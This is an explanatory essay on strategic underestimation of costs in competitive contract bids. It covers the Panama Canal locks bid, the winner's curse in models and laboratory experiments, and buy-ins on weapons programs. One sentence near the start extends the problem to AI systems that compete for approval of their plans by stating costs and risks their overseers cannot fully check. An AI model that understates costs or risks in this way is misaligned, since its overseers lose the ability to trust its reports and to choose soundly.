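# Strategic underestimation of costs and risks in competitive contract bids

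## How competitive contracts are awarded, priced and paid

Strategic underestimation means stating a lower cost, a shorter schedule or a smaller risk than one expects, in order to win a contract or an approval. It can arise wherever a buyer (the public body or other party that invites bids, picks one and pays for the work) has to choose between rival offers before anybody knows what the job will cost. A well-documented example of a very low winning bid is the one for the new locks of the Panama Canal. In 2009 a consortium led by the Spanish builder Sacyr won that contract at $3.12 billion, more than $1 billion below the next offer, according to FreightWaves' *Panama Canal Authority opens bids*. By January 2014 the consortium was demanding another $1.6 billion for cost overruns and threatening to stop work, according to Fortune's *The New Panama Canal Is Leaking Water and Money* (2015).

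The consortium may have misjudged the job, or it may have expected from the start to collect the difference later. A remedy for honest mistakes may do nothing to stop deliberate underbidding, so a buyer needs to know how low bids arise before asking which contract designs and rules prevent them. The same problem arises when AI systems compete to have their plans approved, each stating a cost and a risk that whoever chooses among them cannot fully check.

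### From invitation to final payment

The buyer starts by describing what it wants and, usually, by estimating the cost itself. ENR's *Spanish-Led Team Wins Big Panama Canal Contract* reported that Panama's estimate was $3.48 billion and that the contract covered design as well as construction. Bidders therefore had to price work that had not yet been designed in detail. Nobody knows the true cost at this stage, but the buyer may know more about its site and its wishes than it tells bidders. Sacyr later alleged that Panama had withheld records of earlier dredging that the designers of the cofferdams (temporary dams that keep a work site dry) had needed. A tribunal found the allegation unsubstantiated and dismissed Sacyr's $2.4 billion investment treaty claim, according to the law firm HFW's *Think Before You Elevate* (2025), which relied on press reports and public statements because the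 award is unpublished.

Each bidder then prices the work. It knows its own methods, its suppliers' quotations, how badly it wants the job and whether its bid matches its private estimate, but it does not know what its rivals have concluded. The buyer receives the price without that estimate. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes in *The Drivers of Defence Cost Inflation* (2022) that contractors have significantly more information about risk than the department has, and that the department may misjudge a risk if industry does not pass on what it knows.

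When the bids are opened, the buyer sees how far apart the prices are, which no bidder knew when bidding. The three prices for the locks were $3.12 billion, $4.18 billion and $5.98 billion. According to MarineLink's *Bids Submitted to Build New Panama Canal Locks*, the canal authority had announced that technical merit would count for 55 percent of the decision and price for 45 percent. The Sacyr group came first on both. Some people took the price gap as a warning. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that a representative of Bechtel, the American firm in the second-placed consortium, told the US embassy that Sacyr could not even "pour the concrete" for the price it had bid. Bechtel had just lost, so its opinion deserves less weight, but Panama's vice president, Juan Carlos Varela, also told the US ambassador that something was seriously wrong with a bid $1 billion below the next one.

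Competition ends when the buyer signs the contract. The contractor then learns the true cost as it spends the money, and the buyer learns it later, mostly from the contractor's requests. The price usually changes through a change order, which is a change to the work or its price that both sides agree to after award. Many change orders are unavoidable, because ground conditions differ from what was expected or the buyer wants something new. But a contractor that bid too low can also use change orders to seek a higher price, and the buyer would lose months by replacing it. Fortune describes the Panama consortium as trying, in essence, to renegotiate its low bid, and a partial settlement narrowly averted the stoppage.

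By the time of final payment, the contractor knows from its books what the work cost, but a buyer that agreed a fixed price may never see those books. The two sides can dispute for a decade or more who owes the difference between the cost and the price. The Panama Canal Authority (2025) states in its accounts that four arbitrations over the locks ended in its favor. In another, still open on September 30, 2025, the contractors claimed about $3.96 billion, more than their original price for the whole job. That figure is only what the contractors asked for, so it is weak evidence of what the work cost.

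### Fixed-price, cost-plus and unit-price contracts

The type of contract determines who bears any difference between the bid and the actual cost. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the contractor spends. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. In the common American version, the two sides agree on the fee at the outset and it does not change with actual cost, according to *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US federal buying. The same rules forbid a fee set as a percentage of cost, which would pay the contractor more for spending more. The bid in a cost-plus competition is therefore largely a forecast. The buyer uses it to decide how much money to set aside, and that amount is a ceiling the contractor may exceed only with approval or at its own risk.

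A unit-price contract lies between the two. The bidder quotes a price per cubic meter of rock or per ton of steel, and the buyer pays that price for each unit the job actually uses. It suits work where the tasks are familiar but the quantities are hard to know in advance.

Suppose a bidder puts the cost of a job at 100, but the job ends up costing 130. For simplicity, the fixed and unit prices include no profit, and the cost-plus contractor receives a fee of 8.

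| Contract | What went wrong | Buyer pays | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price | The agreed work cost more than expected | 100 | Loses 30 |
| Cost-plus | The agreed work cost more than expected | 138 | Earns 8 |
| Unit-price, 1,000 units at 0.10 | The job needed 1,300 units | 130 | Breaks even |
| Unit-price, 1,000 units at 0.10 | Each unit cost 0.13 | 100 | Loses 30 |

Incentive contracts use a formula to split cost overruns between the buyer and the contractor. Suppose a contract has a target cost of 100, a target profit of 8, an even split of any overrun and a price ceiling of 120. If the work costs 130, the formula gives a price of 123, but the price ceiling limits the payment to 120, so the contractor loses 10.

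The first row of the table applies only if the price stays at 100. If the contractor obtains 20 in change orders that cost it nothing extra, the buyer pays 120 and the contractor's loss falls to 10. A buyer also cannot always insist on its rights. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it may be unable to enforce a contract's division of risk when doing so would seriously harm the contractor's finances or stop the delivery of essential equipment.

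American policy has nonetheless moved toward fixed prices. The older regulation, *Part 16*, already required them after sealed bidding but let officials choose almost any type for a negotiated contract. Since July 15, 2026, fixed prices have been the default, and the head of an agency must approve exceptions of $100 million or more at the Defense Department and $10 million or more at most civilian agencies. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) notes that the approval rule exempts research and pre-production development of major systems, which is much of the work that is hardest to price.

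Past data offer the policy only weak support. In *Cost and Time Overruns for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, Hofbauer, Sanders and colleagues (2011) examined 104 American weapons programs, including twelve canceled ones, and found smaller average overruns under fixed-price contracts. They warned that the difference may reflect which programs get such contracts, since officials tend to reserve them for work that is already well understood.

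### Measuring cost growth

Cost growth is the rise of actual or forecast cost above a stated earlier estimate. The British ministry uses "cost escalation" for the rise over time in the price of a kind of good, such as from one generation of fighter jet to the next. The choice of earlier estimate can affect measured cost growth more than anything that happens on site. If Panama had paid the whole $1.6 billion demand, the price would have reached $4.72 billion, which is 51 percent above the winning bid but 36 percent above the buyer's own estimate.

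Swedish records show how much a measured cost overrun depends on the baseline estimate. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 road and rail investments through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose 28 percent on average for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but the average rise from the go-ahead decision to final cost was only 7 percent. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the growth during planning. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that most overruns in Dutch projects also arose before construction, between the formal decision to build and the start of work. However, Eliasson cites an Italian study in which authorities overestimated costs beforehand and the large overruns came during construction. Still,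 much of what the infrastructure literature calls an overrun may have happened before any contractor was on site, and low bids cannot have caused increases that came before bidding.

Measured cost growth depends on which price index is used to adjust for inflation. Between the Swedish plans of 2010 and 2014, general prices rose 5 percent and construction costs rose 14 percent. A project whose estimate rose from 100 to 120 over those years grew by about 14 percent in real terms when adjusted for general prices, but by about 5 percent when adjusted for construction costs. The construction index is fairer for judging an estimator, who cannot control the price of asphalt. A finance ministry asking what else the money could have bought would want the general index.

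Changes in quantity can also distort cost comparisons. If a buyer orders 100 aircraft at 10 each and later takes 80 at 12 each, the total bill falls by 4 percent while each aircraft costs 20 percent more. This is a problem in weapons buying because buyers commonly cut orders to stay within budget, which spreads development costs over fewer units. Hofbauer and colleagues counted $86 billion of savings and $124 billion of increases from quantity changes in the programs they studied, so they worked mainly with quantity-adjusted figures. The official reports they used do not explain exactly how the adjustment works.

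The method of averaging can also reverse a finding. In the same study, programs with full competition and at least two bids overran by 32 percent on average, against 23 percent for programs with no competition. Weighting the programs by size changed these averages to 22 and 31 percent.

### Three reasons a winning bid can be too low

A winning bid can be too low even when the firms' estimates are unbiased. When several competent firms estimate the cost of the same job, some may be too high and others too low, so a buyer who takes the lowest price will tend to pick the firm that underestimated most. This is the winner's curse. If it explains low bids, the losing bids should be about right on average, and the winner's error should grow with the uncertainty of the job and the number of rivals. How easily firms can recover money after award should make no difference. Experience helps if firms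 learn to add an allowance for the likelihood that a winning estimate is too low, but it does not make the estimates less noisy.

The second reason is optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect lower costs and shorter schedules than experience warrants. If this is the cause, losing bids should also be too low, as should estimates made without competition, and the error should shrink with feedback. Because optimistic bidders believe their estimates, they don't count on recovering extra costs later, so how easily they could do so should again not matter.

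Deliberate understatement differs on both points. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls it strategic misrepresentation and classes it as lying. In contracting, the bidder knowingly bids below its expected cost to win (a buy-in) and plans to recover the loss through contract changes, follow-on orders or renegotiation (the get-well). *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes bidders who bid artificially low because they expect compensation when the scope of the work grows. Such bids should get lower as losses become easier to recover. Firms will not stop making them as they gain experience, and may well get better at it.

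The best-known attempt to decide between these explanations is based on whether estimators learn from experience. *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (2013) summarizes the evidence that 86 percent of an international sample of 258 transport projects had cost overruns, averaging 28 percent, and that estimates had not improved in 70 years. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, argues that a profession of sincere optimists would have learned by now, so the main cause must be deception.

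Overruns that persist for decades do not prove deception. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, accept that deception happens but showed that choosing projects based on unbiased forecasts also produces overruns on average, and this selection effect does not fade over time. People also need to stay in their posts long enough to learn from their mistakes, and the UK Ministry of Defence reports that military and civilian staff rotate so often that those who made a decision rarely face its consequences. Flyvbjerg's accusation is also aimed at the promoters and forecasters who argue for a project, not the firms that later bid to build it.

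Later work allows for a mixture of sincere and deliberate bias. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* proposes that bias is mostly sincere in small projects and mostly deliberate in big ones with high strategic stakes. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) instead distinguishes the two by political and organizational pressure. Both are plausible, but the effect of pressure is hard to isolate. The US Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015) reports that unit costs grew about 30 percent on weapons programs that set their baselines in tight budget years, compared with about 10 percent on the rest. Tight budgets give everyone a reason to understate costs, but they also make selection stricter, and Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that stricter selection increases the bias even when every forecaster is honest.

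Stronger evidence would come from a bidder's private estimate, which buyers seldom see, or from comparing similar contracts that differ in how easily the winner could later recover the shortfall from a low bid. Without either, the Panama bids remain ambiguous. The winner bid 10 percent less than the buyer's estimate, which was well below both losing bids. The buyer and the winner may have made the same mistake, or the winner may have known the work would cost more than its bid and planned to recover the difference later.

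## Why the lowest of several honest estimates is usually too low

A simple model shows how strong the winner's curse can be. Suppose several firms bid for a job that would cost each of them the same amount. None of them knows that amount, so each makes an estimate that is right on average but contains a random error. With five firms, the lowest estimate reaches the true cost only if all five do, which happens one time in 32. With ten firms, that happens about one time in a thousand.

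If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each estimate equals c plus s times a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The lowest estimate therefore averages c − k(n)s, where k(n) is how far below zero the lowest of n draws falls on average. With two bidders, the lower draw equals the average of the two draws minus half the gap between them. That gap averages 2/√π, so k(2) is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Finding k(n) for more bidders requires a computer or a table, such as the one in the textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, which covers the reverse case, where buyers compete to pay the most.

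The table below uses a true cost of 100 and an s of 10. Each firm naively adds a 5 percent markup to its own estimate.

| Bidders | k(n) | Average lowest estimate | Average winning bid | Winner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 14.6 |

With five bidders, the winner agrees to do work costing 100 for 92.8, although nobody lied and the average estimate was exactly right. Under a cost-plus contract, the final cost would be 13 percent above the winning estimate of 88.4. Each additional bidder increases the loss by less than the one before, but the loss depends heavily on s, the spread of the estimates. With five bidders, a 5 percent markup covers the shortfall only if s is about 4 or less.

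A rational bidder works out what the job would cost if its own estimate were the lowest. In this simple setting, that cost is its estimate plus k(n)s, so with five bidders the bidder adds 11.6 before applying the markup. If all five firms do this, the winning bid averages 105 and the winner earns its 5 percent. With ten bidders, each firm has to add 15.4, so a firm should bid higher when it faces more rivals.

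Correcting its bids does not make a firm profitable if its rivals don't correct theirs. If one firm adds 11.6 and its four rivals add nothing, it wins about one job in thirty. It wins only when its estimate is even further below the others than usual, so it still loses about 2 on each job it wins. A careful firm may have to wait for its rivals to learn to do the same or go bankrupt.

### The origin of the idea in oil leases

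Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) described the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on at one lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three men had to prevent a repeat. The highest bid wins a lease, so the winner tends to be the company that most overestimates the oil.

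They argued that this explained why oil companies earned low returns on offshore leases "year after year". Kagel (2003) recounts in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that many economists doubted firms would keep repeating such an expensive mistake. A more cynical explanation for the warning was that every company would get cheaper leases if rivals took it seriously and lowered their bids.

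Profit records did not settle whether bidders fall for the winner's curse. Companies lost money on average on early offshore leases that attracted seven or more bidders, as the theory would predict. But most leases attracted fewer than six, so firms may have adjusted their bids properly for the competition they expected and then faced more. Researchers turned to laboratory experiments because they could know the true value and control how much each bidder knew.

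In an early experiment, Bazerman and Samuelson asked MBA students to bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners overpaid on average even though the group had guessed too low. A few wild bids strongly affected the average winning bid, and the students had no chance to learn from earlier rounds.

### Construction executives in the laboratory

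Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, compared construction executives who bid for a living with economics students at the University of Houston. The executives came from local companies and had more than 20 years in the industry on average. The lowest bidder won the right to supply an imaginary item and earned its bid minus the item's cost.

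In each round, the experimenters drew a cost at random between $50 and $250. Each bidder privately received an estimate that could be off by up to $6, $12 or $24, depending on the round. Bidders knew this limit and how many rivals they had. After each round they saw all the bids and estimates, the true cost and the winner's profit or loss. The executives started with $20 each to cover losses.

Because the errors in this design are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the lowest of N bidders' estimates falls short of the true cost by an average of ε(N − 1)/(N + 1). When ε is $12, the average shortfall is $7.20 with four bidders and $9.00 with seven. A winner who adds less than this to its estimate will lose money on average.

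The executives did about as badly as the students. In 24 auctions with four bidders, they lost an average of $1.01 per auction, while fully rational bidding would have earned them $5.42. The winning bid was below the break-even level in 67 percent of their auctions and 66 percent of the students'. With so few auctions, the $1.01 loss could be due to chance, but the gap of more than $6 between actual and predicted profit is too large to be explained that way.

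Increasing the number of bidders from four to seven raised the average loss from $0.57 to $1.98 when ε was $12 and from $2.77 to $3.22 when it was $24. The executives bid slightly higher against more rivals, which was the right response, but they did not raise their bids enough. There were only five executives, and two experienced students joined them to make up the group of seven.

In eleven of the seven-bidder auctions, the experimenters also announced the highest estimate that any bidder had received. If all the bidders had already been correcting properly, the announcement would have lowered the winning price by $1.60. Instead the price rose by $2.91, probably because the most optimistic bidders learned that their estimates were far below someone else's. A buyer that shares what it knows about a job may therefore receive higher bids, but its contractor will be less likely to lose money.

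One objection is that the subjects could not lose more than their starting balance, so reckless bids may have been a sensible gamble. Several later experiments tested this, mostly in auctions where the highest bid won. In one, the experimenters gave bidders a steady income to absorb any losses, and in another they reset the balances every round to a level that made bankruptcy impossible. Kagel reports that the overbidding persisted.

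Practice helped, but what bidders learned in small groups did not carry over well to larger ones. In high-bid auctions, students who returned after an earlier session earned an average of $4.32 per auction against two or three rivals but lost $0.54 against five or six. They had apparently learned how far to bid below their estimates in small groups without understanding why they needed to.

### How contractors stay in business

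Executives who fell for the winner's curse on every real job would not last 20 years in business. Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, give three reasons why contractors survive. Experienced firms have learned to judge jobs in ways that help them avoid the curse, the industry lets firms get out of some bids that are too low, and bids differ partly because firms' costs differ.

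Much of the judgment concerns the people behind a job. Kagel (2009), in *Laboratory Experiments*, says that contractors consider whether the architect and owner are known for admitting mistakes in the plans and for accepting cheaper methods that work equally well. That knowledge was useless in the experiment, where one executive jokingly asked who the architect was. General contractors also collect prices from subcontractors, who must stand by their quotations, so their cost estimates are probably less prone to error than estimates of the oil under the seabed.

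A bidder can sometimes escape a low bid by withdrawing it. American public buyers normally treat bids as binding and hold security, usually 10 percent of the price, which a winner forfeits if it refuses to sign the contract. But courts excuse some mistakes, according to the textbook chapter *Mistakes in Bids*. The error must make a significant difference to the price, and the bidder must report it promptly and prove it from its working papers. In one Iowa case, a contractor was able to withdraw its bid because it had recorded a subcontractor's price as $22,000 instead of $220,000.

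The error must also be clerical. The Missouri Supreme Court refused to release a bridge contractor that had used the wrong labor rates and left out sales tax, because it considered both to be errors of judgment. Overestimating how fast a crew can drive piles is also an error of judgment, and honest misestimates of this kind produce the winner's curse. The formal rule therefore protects firms from misplaced decimal points, which lowest-price selection also tends to pick out, but not from optimistic estimates. In practice, owners are sometimes more lenient. Kagel reports that they may let a low bidder withdraw without penalty after a "reasonable" mistake, which he links to the two sides' repeated dealings with each other.

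Checking a suspiciously low bid can also reveal that the firms were pricing different work. The textbook describes a subway contract on which its author's company bid 20 percent below both the next bidder and the owner's estimate. The owner asked the company to confirm its price, which revealed that the company had read the requirements for supporting the tunnels differently. The owner rejected all the bids, clarified the requirements and invited new ones. The company was again the lowest bidder, but at a considerably higher price.

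These protections work best for established firms in familiar markets. A contractor new to a region or type of work has neither the rules of thumb nor the relationships. Kagel thinks, based partly on interviews with contractors, that the winner's curse is very likely to affect new entrants and experienced firms moving into a new segment.

### Whether more bidders always lower the price

Buyers usually assume that more competition means a lower price. This is true when bidders are naive, as the first table shows, but the winner's losses grow as the price falls. If bidders correct for the winner's curse, more rivals push each firm to lower its bid by cutting its profit margin, but also give it a reason to raise its bid by adding a larger allowance for error.

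In the example with a true cost of 100, a firm whose estimate is right should bid about 117 against four rivals and 121 against nine, if it keeps its 5 percent markup. The winning bid averages 105 in both cases, because the lowest of ten estimates is further below the true cost than the lowest of five. If profit margins then fell, the price would fall too. This was the prediction for the executives' experiment. When ε was $12, rational bidders would have earned $5.08 per auction with four bidders and $3.97 with seven, so the buyer would have paid less even though no firm should have lowered its bid.

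Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, found that firms' allowance for error can be large enough to reverse the usual result that more competition lowers the price. They studied contracts auctioned by the State of New Jersey, using a statistical model in which part of the cost is common to all firms and part is specific to each. For a large subset of the auctions, the median price the state paid rose as competition increased. An earlier draft, Hong (2000), describes the data as state transportation department auctions from 1989 to 1997. It found that highway work came very close to the pure case in which all firms face the same unknown cost, while in bridge repair the firms' own costs mattered too.

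This is evidence that contractors correct for the winner's curse, not that they suffer from it. But the model estimates what firms believed about their costs from their bids, assuming they bid rationally, and does not use records of what the jobs finally cost. If some of the firms were naive, these estimates would be wrong, which is a reasonable worry given the executives' results in the laboratory.

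Other evidence on the number of bidders is also mixed. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found that oil companies bid more cautiously against more rivals when they were very uncertain about a lease's value. The pattern disappeared in a sale where companies had bid before and already owned closely related tracts. In procurement, Somaini found that the five largest firms did not bid lower on projects near their competitors' plants. They may have feared the winner's curse, but firms whose private costs tend to rise and fall together could behave the same way.

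### When the winner's curse is not the explanation

A low bidder may be able to do the job for less. A firm with idle crews and equipment gives up less by taking on another contract than a busy firm does. Kagel reports that overhead and idle capacity often decide who submits the lowest construction bid. During the experiment, one executive asked what his overhead was supposed to be, but the question had no answer because every bidder had the same cost.

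If half the variance in the five firms' estimates comes from real cost differences and half from error, the lowest estimate still averages 88.4, but that firm's true cost averages 94.2. The firm has therefore underestimated by 5.8 instead of 11.6, and with a 5 percent markup it loses only 1.4. A buyer who sees a wide gap between bids cannot tell from the gap alone how much of it is error.

Experience can also remove the problem, at least in familiar conditions. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, ran auctions with dealers at a sports-card show in Tucson. The dealers avoided the winner's curse in roles they knew, but often suffered from it when another bidder had better information, a position dealers are rarely in. Kagel suspects that their habit of buying cheaply to resell at a profit happened to protect them, but general contractors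 have no such habit.

A company's own estimators can also undo its correction. Kagel repeats a story from a friend who was a geologist at a major oil company. When the bidding department began to bid so far below the geologists' estimates that the company won very few leases, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill. This is only an anecdote, but a construction estimator who wants the work could similarly cancel out the firm's correction by leaving a little out of each estimate.

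Buy-ins need a separate explanation. *Construction Bidding and the Winner's Curse* counts them among the reasons contractors suffer from the curse, but a firm that buys in has not misjudged the cost, so a better estimate would not raise its bid. A firm that would lose little by defaulting also has a reason to bid low, because it keeps the profit if costs are low and defaults if they are high. *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction* (Decarolis, 2009) analyzes this problem and one response to it, awarding the contract to the bid closest to the average.

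Experienced contractors can therefore stay in business even if they don't bid accurately. Contractors told Dyer and colleagues that they sometimes lose a lot of money on a single job, and that renegotiation and change orders can reduce such losses without eliminating them. A firm that has underbid by honest mistake should raise its price when it learns that its rivals' estimates are much higher, but a deliberate underbidder has no such reason to change its bid because it already expects the work to cost more than that.

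## Underbidding to win later work in weapons programs

A firm that deliberately underbids on a weapons program can often recover its loss through later orders, because the firm that develops an aircraft or missile usually goes on to build it without competition. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* lists two ways a firm that underbids, or "buys in", may expect to recover its loss: unnecessary or overpriced change orders, and follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices".

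The definition depends on what the bidder expected, which an official can rarely prove. The companion clause, *3.501-2 General*, directs contracting officers to stop the contractor from recovering its loss through the pricing of change orders or follow-on contracts, but it does not forbid buying in. It also directs them to seek a price commitment for as much of the program as practical.

The September 2025 rewrite of the regulation, the *FAR Overhaul* text, changed only some cross-references and a hyphen in these rules. Bradley (2025), in *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, adopted it for the Commerce Department from January 15, 2026. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, and the main changes listed in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* do not include buying-in. A change to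 the guidance on options, one of the recommended safeguards, may matter more. The law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* reports that the rewrite moved best practices for using options out of the regulation into a separate guide.

### How the winner becomes the only supplier

Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011) describe the usual sequence of contracts in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Several firms may work on early concepts, and typically two then compete for the main development contract, which covers the detailed design, the tooling and the first test units. The winner sells the finished weapon to the government in yearly lots for as long as 20 years. No other firm bids on these lots, and the two sides negotiate a separate price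 for most of them, usually a fixed one.

The buyer could preserve competition by paying two firms to develop rival weapons, but development can cost tens of billions of dollars, and firms will not normally pay for it themselves. According to Dominy and colleagues, Peck and Scherer's 1962 study of defense economics included a search for commercial products of the 1950s with development costs on a similar scale. The closest were nylon, color television and the jet airliner, and government money had helped to develop the last two.

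Once development ends, the winner has the tooling and a workforce that knows the design. According to Acquisition Talk's *What causes buy-ins on production?*, it often owns the intellectual property too, and production and later support make up about 90 percent of a program's total cost. Losing has also become more dangerous. Eleven American firms could build fixed-wing combat aircraft in 1960, but only three could by the late 1990s. After Boeing lost the competition for the F-35 fighter in 2001, nine years passed without another fighter development contract.

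Dominy and colleagues conclude that production earns the winner more than it could get from other investments of similar risk. Much of this extra profit comes from the buyer learning the actual costs late. Lockheed Martin received contracts for two successive lots of 24 F-22 fighters in 2004 and 2005, but nobody knew the actual cost of the first lot until about 2007 or 2008. If the company found a cheaper way to build the aircraft in the meantime, it kept the savings on both lots, and possibly on a third, before the negotiated price reflected the lower cost.

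A contractor that expects to profit from production can afford to lose money on development, even if it never overcharges. It cannot simply add an old development loss to the next production price, because it must certify its cost data as accurate and knowingly padding an estimate is a crime.

### How later profit lowers the opening bid

Suppose two firms bid for a fixed-price contract to develop a weapon, and both know that development will cost either of them c = 1,000. The winner also expects later work whose extra profit is worth R = 300 today, so winning with a bid of b gains it b − c + R. A bid of 800 would gain the winner 100, so its rival would bid slightly less. The bidding stops at c − R, which is 700.

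R depends on when the later work would start and how certain it is. Extra profit of 66 a year for ten years, starting in the sixth year, is worth about 300 today at a discount rate of 8 percent. If there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer will cancel the program before production, R falls to about 240 and the bid rises to about 760.

If the price stays at 700, the winner loses 300 on development and earns it back later. The buyer pays no more in total than if development and production had both been priced at cost. But the buyer approved the weapon believing that development would cost 700, and may have chosen the wrong firm. A company with a development cost of 1,050 that expects 400 of extra profit later would bid 650 and beat the cheaper developer.

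The outcome is worse for the buyer if it ends up paying the full 1,000 for development. Cost growth is then 300 divided by 700, or 43 percent, and the winner still collects its later profit. Bidders who expect this will bid even lower. If the winner expects to recover a share g of its shortfall during development, its loss is (1 − g)(c − b), and the bidding stops when that loss equals R:

b = c − R/(1 − g)

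If the bidder can recover half the shortfall, the bid falls from 700 to 400. As g approaches 1, the formula no longer sets a lower limit, and only the buyer's disbelief keeps bids from falling further.

Under a cost-plus contract, g equals 1 for allowable costs, so a bidder that states 700 and spends 1,000 gets its 1,000 back. If the two sides set the fee at 8 percent of the estimate, the low figure reduces the fee from 80 to 56. That loss of 24 is small compared with later profit worth 300. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the same understatement would cost the bidder 300, and the bidder would need enough cash to survive until production began.

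Firms spend their own money to win these competitions. Seven teams reportedly spent about $100 million each on proposals for the fighter that became the F-22. Northrop reached the final round, lost, and wrote off $73 million in 1989 and $66 million in 1990. This shows that the firms valued the later work, but spending on a proposal is different from understating a cost. Some of the money went into better designs, which the buyer wanted.

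### How much weapons costs have grown

A RAND study by Arena, Leonard, Murray and Younossi (2006) examined official reports on 46 completed weapons programs from 1970 to 2000. Its main result, according to *Fixed-Price Development Contracts* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Lu, 2012), was that costs grew by 46 percent on average after adjustment. Development costs rose by similar amounts in each decade. RAND's average is close to the 43 percent in the example only by coincidence, since it covers total program cost and the example covers only development.

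Gansler and colleagues place that average growth between the decision to begin system development and the decision to begin production. Because the figure is for the total cost of completed programs, it more likely covers the period from the decision to begin development to the end of the program. An estimate made when development begins already follows years of concept work, so growth from the first public estimate could be larger.

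The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, adds up the cost growth across all major weapons programs. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Addressing Cost Growth of Major Department of Defense Weapons Systems* (2009) gives GAO's totals as $42 billion for 75 programs in 2000 and $295 billion for 95 programs in 2007. The 2007 programs were expected to cost $1.6 trillion altogether, about 23 percent more than originally estimated. Total cost growth reached $402 billion by 2011, in 2010 prices.

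The GAO's 23 percent is compatible with RAND's 46 percent because many of the programs in the GAO's total were unfinished and could still become more expensive, while RAND's had all ended. Growth in the GAO's dollar totals also does not reliably show whether estimates were getting worse, because the list of programs changes as old ones finish and new ones start.

### How much of the growth comes from low bids

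Buy-ins are only one possible cause of this growth. Senator Carl Levin and the GAO named four main factors as unrealistic cost and schedule estimates, unrealistic performance expectations, immature technology, and requirements that changed during development. Gansler and colleagues add changes in budgets and quantities. Neither list gives the share of growth due to each cause, including low initial estimates. Even if the share due to low estimates were known, it would reflect sincere optimism and officials' own reasons for accepting a low figure as well as buy-ins.

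Dominy and colleagues found too few uncompeted development contracts for a fair comparison with competed ones. They also found it difficult to separate the cost of the work in the original contract from the cost of changes that the Defense Department ordered later. As a result, there is "virtually no direct evidence" that competition holds down development costs, although the law favors competition for that reason.

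Cuts in quantity probably explain little of RAND's average, because analysts usually adjust such figures for quantity as well as inflation. Tight budgets may explain more, based on the 2015 Pentagon figures, but low bids could have caused part of the extra cost growth in tight budget years. The shrinking number of contractors is a weaker explanation. At the 2008 Senate hearing, Senator Tom Coburn pointed out that the same problems existed 30 years earlier, when there were three times as many firms.

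Technical difficulty is harder to separate from buying in because genuine uncertainty about costs can hide a deliberate underestimate. David Soergel told Congress in 1975 that neither buyer nor seller can precisely predict the cost of an undeveloped design, especially one that uses new technology. He blamed buy-ins on the government's habit of making contractors propose very similar designs. Acquisition Talk adds that rivals with similar designs compete mainly on price, and that new technology makes it easier for the winner to deny responsibility for an overrun.

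Satellites provide a partial test of the idea that firms bid low to win later production. The government often buys only a few, under a single contract for development and construction, so there is no long production run to win. If later production were the main motive, satellite bids should be more realistic. But Dominy and colleagues found that satellite competitors tend to propose radical innovations and optimistic schedules that prove unachievable. These contracts usually reimburse costs, which in the model could be enough to produce low bids even when there is little later profit. Sincere optimism about difficult technology would lead to the same kind of proposals.

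Two American cruise missiles with overlapping abilities, JASSM and SLAM-ER, competed for support during the 1990s. JASSM's lower estimated price gave it an important advantage in official comparisons of cost and effectiveness. Its average unit price then almost doubled, which erased that advantage. Dominy and colleagues think the rivalry may have encouraged JASSM's ambitious price goal, but they could not tell whether it changed the outcome of either program.

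### Pricing production before the competition ends

A buyer that reduces R should expect higher opening bids. Suppose the bidders in the example must also quote binding prices for later lots, and this removes 200 of the 300 in extra profit. The development bid would rise from 700 to 900. The weapon would look more expensive, but the bid would be closer to the cost of development.

Priced options let the buyer order later lots at prices the firm quoted while it still had a rival. The regulation recommends options that cover the program's full requirement, or a single price for several years' production. These prices are hard to set because the firm must quote them before the weapon's design is finished. A cautious firm will add a large allowance for error, and a reckless one may promise a price that ruins it. Options also run out, as they eventually do for Boeing's KC-46 tanker, and the buyer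 then has to negotiate the price of any further aircraft with a sole supplier.

Long price commitments are easier to make when the product already exists in some form. In 1984 the Air Force held a competition for fighter engines because it was unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's. General Electric offered a version of an engine it had developed for the B-1 bomber. The Air Force demanded six years of cost projections from both companies and held them to those figures through fixed or capped prices from the first production lot. The Air Force got more reliable engines and better warranties.

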